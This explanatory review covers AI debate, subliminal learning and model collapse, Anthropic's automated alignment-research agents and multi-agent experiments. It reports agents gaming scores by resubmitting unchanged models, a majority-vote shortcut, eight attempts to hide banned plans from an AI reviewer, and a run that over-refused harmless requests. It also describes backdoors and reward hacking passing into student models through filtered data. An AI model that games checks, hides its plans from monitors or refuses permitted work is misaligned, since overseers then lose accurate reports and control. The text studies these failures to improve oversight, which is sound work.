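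Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average gain close to zero. But a cautious estimator can also reject some true claims. They measure how fragile an argument is with a number ρ (rho). If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of changing. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find it works has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

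The honest prover's guaranteed average payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1/4,000 if ρ is 4 and one millionth if ρ is 10. The estimator must keep its errors smaller than this, which takes more computation. The published bound on the estimator's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. A revision dated July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

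Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train small Llama models to play this game on reading questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's subclaims drifted from the claims they were meant to support. They blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what reinforcement learning can teach, and say the problem isn't just one of scale. That conclusion seems premature, since their models often couldn't write coherent subclaims. They also didn't test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

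### "Multi-agent debate" is a different method

Since a 2023 paper by Yilun Du and colleagues, researchers have also used "debate" to mean a method for improving answers. Several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's drafts and revise their own. A majority vote can then choose the final answer. Elasky and colleagues point out that this differs from debate before a judge. The copies don't have to convince a weaker supervisor, and none gains by defeating another.

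As with other groups of agents, the fair comparison for a debate is with the same number of independent attempts. Three copies writing three drafts each produce nine answers in total. If nine independent answers to a yes-or-no question each have a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote is right 73% of the time, without any discussion.

Discussion can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. When all the judges on a panel were the same model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority corrected theirs. On panels of different models, the pattern reversed.

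## A teacher model and its student: traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers can also train a model without a judge through distillation, in which a student model learns directly from a teacher model's output. They usually want a cheaper model that keeps much of a stronger one's skill. But the student can also acquire traits that nobody can see in the teacher's text. If models keep training on model output for many generations, rare material can also disappear from that output.

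### What the student learns to match

A student can learn from its teacher in two ways. In the first, which *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) calls hard-label distillation, the teacher writes text and the student learns to predict it token by token. In the second, soft-label distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. If the teacher writes "Paris" after "The capital of France is", the text shows only that choice, while the probabilities also show how likely the teacher was to write "located", "Lyon" or "owl".

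Probabilities carry more information per token, so the student needs fewer training steps. They also give an unwanted trait more ways through.

### Numbers from a teacher that prefers owls

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. A typical request gave five numbers, such as 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and asked for up to ten more. Software discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They then took a copy of the same base model, without the owl instruction, and trained it as the student on the remaining lists.

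The student tended to name owls when asked afterwards about its preferences. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, gave the same answer 12% of the time. The control is necessary because training on thousands of number lists might by itself change which animal a model names.

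The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In a more worrying version, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. Its student gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from the training data.

### Why a shared starting point matters

The transfer mainly happened when teacher and student were the same model. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem about a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher. In its simplest form, suppose training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount d. The student takes one small training step, s, towards the teacher's outputs on some unrelated prompts. Then

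d · s = η × |J d|²

where η is the size of the step and J records how much each output on those prompts moves when each weight moves. The left side measures how far the student moves in the teacher's direction. The right side contains a square, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect at all on its answers to those prompts.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. The teacher and student both start with a and b at zero. A model's liking for owls is a + b, and the number it writes is 2a − b. Training raises both of the teacher's weights by 0.1, so its liking for owls rises by 0.2 and its number by 0.1. The student is trained only to match the teacher's number. This training changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the number, which raises a by 0.04 and lowers b by 0.02. The student now writes the same number as the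 teacher, and its liking for owls has risen by 0.02, a tenth of the teacher's rise.

A student from a different base might compute the number as a − 2b. Training it to match the same number raises a by 0.02 and lowers b by 0.04, so its liking for owls falls by 0.02. The same training can therefore raise or lower the trait, depending on the model's internal connections.

The theorem covers one small step, while real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee that later steps continue in the same direction. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The student trained only on the teacher's extra outputs for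 images of random noise, yet it recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

About 78% of the student's training steps pointed slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before. Very small but persistent contributions were therefore enough for the student to learn to recognize digits.

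The theorem also doesn't rule out transfer without a shared start. Tang and colleagues tested this in thousands of training runs with small language models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student had. When the two had different initial weights and had been trained on their original data in a different order, the figure was 19%. Among these successful students, the median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points with the same model and 0.8 points with the different one. A different base therefore greatly weakens the effect, though the largest gain between such models was 61 points.

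### Replications and larger traits

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the number experiment with freely available models and added new traits. The strongest effects were for politicians. One student based on the Qwen model named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for its control. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals. Gemma, a Google model, showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none, but the researchers don't know why.

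A favourite animal is a harmless trait that one sentence of instructions can instil. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried traits that are harder to produce. They trained a teacher to count letters in phrases, then had it answer ordinary questions unrelated to spelling. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student scored 26.6% after training on answers to the same questions from the model without the counting training. A variant that trained only some of the model's layers raised the student's score to 59.8%, still far below its teacher's 95.2%.

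Another teacher learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student was trained only on numbers, but it answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never when the prompt had a man's name or no name. A hidden rule like this, which changes behaviour only after a trigger, is called a backdoor.

The third trait was cheating. The teacher played chess against a program it could beat only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. The researchers had adjusted the teacher's internal activity so that it always tried to cheat. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of non-cheating teachers. Agents can also copy cheating from a shared record without any training, but here the tendency was in the student's weights,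 so it would remain wherever the model was used. Reward hacking that arises in one developer's training could spread to other models in this way.

Some traits pass less easily. Another teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. Its student picked up part of this skill when trained on the teacher's probabilities, but learned only the format of the answers when trained on the teacher's written text.

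### What decides how much gets through

Ordinary training choices strongly affect whether a student picks up its teacher's traits. Many developers save money by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small add-on called a low-rank adapter, which can shift the model in only a few directions. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats. A student with the smallest possible adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change.

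*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had already attributed the effect to such adapters, known technically as LoRA. Feng and colleagues argue that the adapter matters because it restricts how the model can change. Students with larger adapters also acquired the trait strongly when the researchers penalised large changes to the adapters, as did a student with no adapter when trained on far more data. Tang and colleagues also found transfer without adapters. The artefact explanation therefore seems wrong. However, the 87% is close to a worst case, because Feng and colleagues reported each kind of student at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer.

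*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a more specific explanation. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the numbers builds a similar shift into the student. Some traits, such as a preference for raccoons or frogs, don't transfer. The explanation fits this finding, because adding the direction for one of these traits to the model doesn't produce the preference either. It fits the newer skills less well. The best single shift Dubiński and colleagues found for counting letters reached 48.8%, well short of their best student.

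### When each generation trains on the last

A student can gain traits through subliminal learning, but repeated training on model output can also make models lose information. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the name model collapse to a process in which each generation of models learns from the previous one's output and the original distribution is gradually lost, starting with its rarest parts. If a phrase appears in one sentence in 500 on average and a model writes 1,000 sentences, there is a 14% chance (0.998^1000) that the phrase never appears, and a successor trained only on those sentences can't learn it.

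Researchers fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between (lower is better). The first model scored 34 on real text, and later generations scored 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

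The simplest case is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Draw 100 samples from one, fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood (choosing the curve that makes the samples most probable), draw 100 samples from the new curve, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate comes out a little low. With n samples, the expected variance after k generations is

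original variance × ((n − 1)/n)^k

With 100 samples, the expected variance falls 1% per generation, to about 37% of the original after 100 generations. The median is lower, at about 13%, because a few runs with high variance pull up the average.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes the 1% bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero. This happens because random errors multiply. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original value. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculate that the number of generations this takes is roughly proportional to the number of samples. With the huge datasets that developers use, sampling error alone would therefore cause collapse very slowly. OPT-125m deteriorated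 within a few generations, probably because real models make other errors too and because the researchers generated text by searching for likely continuations, which favours common phrases from the start.

All these examples discard most or all of the old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that data on the internet accumulate instead. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. Errors on held-out stories rose when each model's stories replaced the previous set, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the original ones. More data alone doesn't explain the difference, since models trained on equally large sets of purely generated stories also got worse.

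The bell curve shows why keeping the data helps. If each generation adds 100 samples to the pile and fits the whole pile, each new batch is a smaller share of the total and does less damage. The expected loss of variance is then about

(1/100) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

which never exceeds 1.65%. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove a limit of 2% for 100 original samples, whatever the size of the later batches.

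| Generations | Expected variance if new data replace old | Expected variance if all data are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% |
| 500 | under 1% | 98.4% |

Keeping the data doesn't always prevent losses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image models still got slowly worse and stopped drawing details such as glasses on faces. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even when real data is mixed with generated data. The disagreement is probably partly about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider it avoided if the error stays below some limit, which is easier than recovering the true distribution. Turgeman and Tirer's bell curve needs new real data as well as the old to recover it. Any fixed share of new real data in each batch is eventually enough, but progress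 slows once more than half of each batch comes from the model.

### What a filter can guarantee

A filter can guarantee what it checks, such as that a dataset contains only numbers or never mentions owls. This offers some protection when a trait leaves readable traces. In experiments on what Feng and colleagues call phantom transfer, a teacher told to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, answers ordinary questions. An AI judge that knows the target then removes suspicious answers. The preference still passes to students, even ones with a different base model. But later researchers found faint signs of the preference in the text, which people and AI judges could often recognise, so a better filter might stop some of the transfer.

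Number lists contain much less for a filter to detect. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-preferring teacher's numbers from a control's, and it did barely better than chance. The lists can still carry a signal. Tang and colleagues replaced every number from a biased teacher with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher used each number overall, and 40% to 92% of the transfer survived in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. A student trains on thousands of lists, so it can pick up a slight excess of some numbers that is invisible in any one list.

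Using an AI to filter training data can itself introduce bias. In a method called logit-linear selection, researchers use a teacher model's probabilities to pick examples from an existing set of paired answers. A student trained on those examples can acquire the teacher's bias, even though the teacher wrote none of them. The researchers pick examples specifically to transfer the bias, so an ordinary filter should do much less harm, but a dataset written entirely by people may still be unsafe if a model chose which examples to keep.

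No filter can restore what is missing, either. If the teacher never wrote a rare phrase, only the original data can supply it.

Developers therefore need to know which model wrote or selected their data, and to test that model as well as its output. Using a teacher with a different base model from the student's reduces the risk further. Developers can also compare the student with a control student, as these experiments did, but this only reveals traits they think to test for. For example, one student answered in French only when the prompt contained a woman's name, so tests without such names would have missed the problem.

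## AI researchers that retrain other models: Anthropic's alignment experiment

In distillation and AI feedback, people still decide how to train the model. In 2026, researchers working with Anthropic handed much of that decision to agents doing alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak in other models with little human help. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported that agents had mitigated ten kinds of failure in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later retitled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which describes the evidence better.

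### What the agents could change

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something under pressure that contradicts its own belief |
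| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, the researchers picked a small open model that often showed it. Four agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of published methods. Then five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of everyone's results, chose a method, described it in a short paper and then trained the target model. Writing the paper first kept the agent from inventing a rationale to fit the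 result. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the result and its code to a shared forum.

The agents could change the target model in almost any way, including training it on new examples, training it to prefer one answer over another, or pushing its internal activity in a chosen direction. Each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). The agents could not use test questions or copy answers from Claude or any larger model, so a good score couldn't be the result of distillation from a better-behaved model. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code before each run and blocked methods that broke these rules.

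In the work on deception, the target model, Gemma-2-2B, can say that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but it may say something else if the user offers a tip for a pleasing answer or asks it to continue a document that names Sydney. The winning method trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. To keep the model from contradicting everything, the agent added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one.

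### How the researchers scored a fix

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The agents knew their names and the target model's starting scores, but never saw the questions. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, found by multiplying the n shares together and taking the nth root. If a method closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43. If it makes no improvement on one benchmark, its score is zero.

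The researchers hid one further benchmark, which tested the same weakness in a new setting, in files that the operating system stopped the agents from reading. They also used Petri, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios and talks to the model while another rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Finally, they applied the chosen methods to larger models.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and Petri scores improved in almost every comparison. These results are fairly good evidence that the agents changed the models' behaviour and didn't just raise their scores.

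But the last gains on the leaderboard may not have made the models much safer. On deception, the original model scored 7.5 in Petri. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered that to 5.4, while the winner lowered it to 5.7. On prompt injection, the winner was only slightly better than a mid-ranked method, at 2.1 against 2.5. The researchers made this comparison for only these two failures, so they can't tell whether safety had stopped improving or was still improving slowly.

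### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

For comparison, the team recruited 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours per idea to design a training method under the same rules. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures.

On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents overtook that idea after 6.4 hours on average. On three, no human idea scored above zero once the researchers excluded methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

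Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure and saw a score for each. Picking the best of 150 also inflates the top score by chance. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 8 points better than it was.

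Anthropic's summary makes the agents' advantage over human researchers look larger than it probably is. It says the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six researchers closed 20% on average. But it also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which suggests that this proposal closed roughly two thirds of the gap. Much of the difference between 85% and 20% therefore comes from comparing the agents' best work with average human work. The best human proposal for deception used the same basic mechanism as the agents' best method.

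The experiment provides more evidence about cost than about ability. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while a researcher cost $150 an hour. Excluding GPUs, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours.

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, and the researchers suggest that agents may no longer need guidance from experienced people. However, all the agents had read the human literature first, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy built on one published technique. In a small test on sycophancy, agents without internet access closed 29% of the gap when they had the literature survey and 21% when they didn't, though repeated runs varied by more than this difference.

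### When a weaker model supervises a stronger one

Anthropic may eventually want its models to align more capable successors. Researchers study a small version of this problem called weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model trains on a weak model's answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used weak models to stand in for human supervisors, because people will struggle to judge the work of an AI much more capable than they are. If the strong model only imitates the answers, it also learns the weak model's mistakes. Researchers hope it will instead draw on what it already knows and outperform the weak model.

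The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

(result − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60, the ceiling is 80, and the strong model reaches 75 with weak supervision, the result is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75. A value of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one.

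Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported a trial in which agents worked on this problem themselves. Two researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap between two small Qwen models. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 of it in five days, using about 800 hours of agent time and $18,000. This comparison is fairer than the one in August because the people could also learn from their results, although they had far fewer working hours. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical.

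The agents developed their methods on chat tasks, and the methods transferred unevenly to mathematics and coding. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, while the second best recovered 0.75 in mathematics and made coding worse. Anthropic also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its full training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. That was one early attempt, but it is the only one at the scale that matters to a developer.

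Some agents also gamed the measure. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. Anthropic disqualified the entry, which had nothing to do with learning from a weak supervisor. A more basic limit is that calculating the gap recovered requires the correct answers, which nobody would have for an AI whose work people can't check.

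Chen and colleagues later ran a more realistic test, in which Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tested over 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The agent was also working directly to improve the final audit score, while Anthropic's own training has to address many other problems, such as political bias.

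### Research without a score to raise

In all these trials, the agents had a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on research questions that have no set score. They took one question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data of an unexpected kind. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented GPUs to produce a paper, which one of the original paper's authors then graded.

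The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and sent their drafts to outside AI reviewing tools. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first approaches, but discarded them after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data from a model's internal signals and, when these failed, argued that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half their budget for model use unspent.

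An AI reviewer rated the agents' drafts but never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to redesign the experiments or start again. Small improvements are enough when a method already works a little and a test can detect further gains, but they don't help much when the whole approach is wrong.

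Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders, who had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions, knew that an AI had written the work. Some of the lead researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. But a rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and they concede that AI progress may not depend on this kind of open-ended research. Anthropic suggests that agents could make up for poor judgement by running many cheap experiments, which seems plausible wherever a cheap and trustworthy test exists.

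### Does the loop feed itself?

Better models make better research agents, which could in turn produce better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyses this loop using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities around it.

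As a simplified example, suppose 1% better models raise research output by 0.5%, and 1% more research output makes models 0.8% better. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.8 gives 0.4, so a 10% improvement in models leads to another 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, for a total of about 17%. If the product were above 1, each round would add more than the one before, and the acceleration would sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loops are currently too weak for that, though they seem to be getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their numbers "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as models improve. That depends partly on whether agents improve at research in general or only at scored tasks, which is why the results of Kirgis and colleagues matter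 here.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if it is right, it doesn't imply a large speed-up. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would take 74% of its former time, or run about 1.35 times as fast. That fits Anthropic's finding of no sustained twofold acceleration. Running more agents on the remaining work would help, but with diminishing returns.

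The time each round of the loop takes also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that AI capability can't grow towards infinity at a fixed date unless that time quickly shrinks towards zero. If training and testing a new model takes six months, only two rounds fit into a year, however much each one adds to capability.

AI capability could improve faster than alignment because alignment experiments may take longer to run. Each fix in Chen and colleagues' experiment took half an hour to train, so the agents could try hundreds. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and fixes for those would take much longer to test.

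### Who checks the test?

Agents can improve only what a test measures, so people still have to judge whether the test is good. Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents a poor test, a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2% and −12% on two others that the team had not seen. The negative figure means that the model got worse. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark had the same problem, with almost no average gain on the others.

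A wider set of benchmarks helps, but it can still miss side effects. In a week-long run on a larger model, the highest-scoring version reached 48 points but refused more harmless requests. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6. The researchers had expected agents to find this shortcut and added a check for it, but they couldn't have added one for a side effect they hadn't thought of.

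The check on general abilities was also fairly weak. In the main experiment, the winning methods for all ten failures lowered the target model's instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods still passed because the check, with 200 test prompts, could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

A monitor also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, and one such attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard. In eight, the agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the AI that reviewed it. The monitor ran on Opus 4.8, like the agents, and relied partly on their written reasoning, so the true number may be higher, and a model that hid its intentions better would be harder to catch.

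Many alignment questions have no benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that agents working on such questions could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then trust a misaligned model, even if no AI had tried to deceive them. Debate between AIs might expose some of these errors, but its results so far are mixed.

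Checking also takes up some of the time agents save. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Of those who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

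## Agents as equals with no one in charge: Anthropic's experiments of August 2026

Splitting a job among agents is easier when a lead agent or a person decides who does what. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports what happened when agents shared a forum, a market or a machine with no one in charge.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways such groups fail. In miscoordination, the agents want the same outcome but their actions don't fit together. In conflict, agents with partly different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them and no worse for the others. In collusion, agents cooperate where people need them to compete or check each other.

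Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models improve. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing a goal that clashes with everyone else's interests.

### A search for software flaws

Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could post in a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate judge agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic had other agents work alone, each on an assigned part of the code.

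Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group used about 100,000 tokens per flaw and the independent agents used about 310,000, so the group looks three times as efficient.

However, roughly half of the group's flaws were outside the projects' core directories, the only places the independent agents were told to search. Counting only the flaws in the core raises the group's figure to about 200,000 tokens per flaw, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this basis. The remaining gap is hard to interpret. With only 21 flaws, chance could explain much of it, and the group's figure still includes the tokens it used outside the core.

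Much of the group's lead therefore seems to come from its freedom to look wherever flaws were easiest to find. Developers could make the comparison fairer by giving independent agents the same freedom. But 45 identical agents with no forum might all start in the same place, and then a forum would help just by spreading them out.

The two methods mostly found different flaws, with only 12 in common. Even with four times as many tokens, the group missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. Its members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such coordination will eventually beat uncoordinated searching. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, thinks coordination matters more in a real attack than in this test, because many agents can act before defenders respond and one agent can tell another what kind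 of weakness to look for.

### Miscoordination on a shared program

In a search for flaws, an agent that misses one doesn't spoil anyone else's work. To test agents that depend on each other, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared store of code. Anthropic told some groups just to form teams, gave others a list of teams to form (programmers, artistic directors, play testers), and in others made one agent chief executive to hand out assignments.

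The three kinds of instructions made little difference. All the games were bad. Their interfaces were baffling, and they ran too fast or too slowly for a person to play. This is another sign that appointing a lead agent doesn't by itself make a group work well.

The five models did differ in how they worked together. Anthropic measured this in two ways. The first was the share of proposed changes that the group merged, meaning that it accepted them into the main version of the game. The second was code sharing, which measures how far agents worked on the same files. From Anthropic's description, an agent's score is

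code sharing = Σ w(1 − w) / Σ w

where w is the fraction of a file's code that the agent wrote, and the sums cover all the files it worked on. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.18. An agent that wrote half of each scores 0.5. The formula gives little credit for small edits to other agents' files if the agent mostly works on its own.

Agents running on the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, and their changes often conflicted. In groups of 80, the Sonnet agents proposed 876 changes and the Opus agents proposed 980, but both groups merged few of them because the agents abandoned changes that conflicted. Their merge rate also fell steeply as the groups grew.

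Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by avoiding each other. The median agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files, so its changes had little to conflict with. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared work, and even its code sharing was low in absolute terms. A high merge rate can therefore mean either that agents have learned to cooperate or that they have stopped trying to. Neither merge rate nor code sharing measures whether the parts form a good game, and in this experiment they never did.

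### Identical agents make identical choices

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time. Each had to name its branch (its separate copy of the code), and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where agents could write about anything, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can translate its own source code. Those agents could talk to each other, but the ones with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

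These coincidences are harmless, but they make serious failures more likely to happen at once. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 10% chance of making a certain bad decision in each round. On average, three of them will make it per round, whether or not they think alike. If their choices are independent, ten or more will make it in the same round only about once in 2,200 rounds, but if they always choose alike, all 30 will make it in one round out of ten. A bank or a power grid that could easily cope with three failures at a time might not survive 30.

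Similarity between agents needn't be harmful. Hammond and colleagues discuss the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but mutual betrayal leaves both worse off than mutual cooperation. Some philosophers argue that a player facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate, since the copy will probably make the same choice. Anthropic had agents play the game repeatedly and let them talk. The agents all settled on the same strategy, as this argument assumes, but then they all betrayed each other at the same time and lost most of the rewards of cooperation.

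The agents did no better when Anthropic asked them to manage jobs for a shared system that could handle only a limited number at once. With no way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a turn up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Each agent had a reason to send requests more often than the others, but together they clogged the queue.

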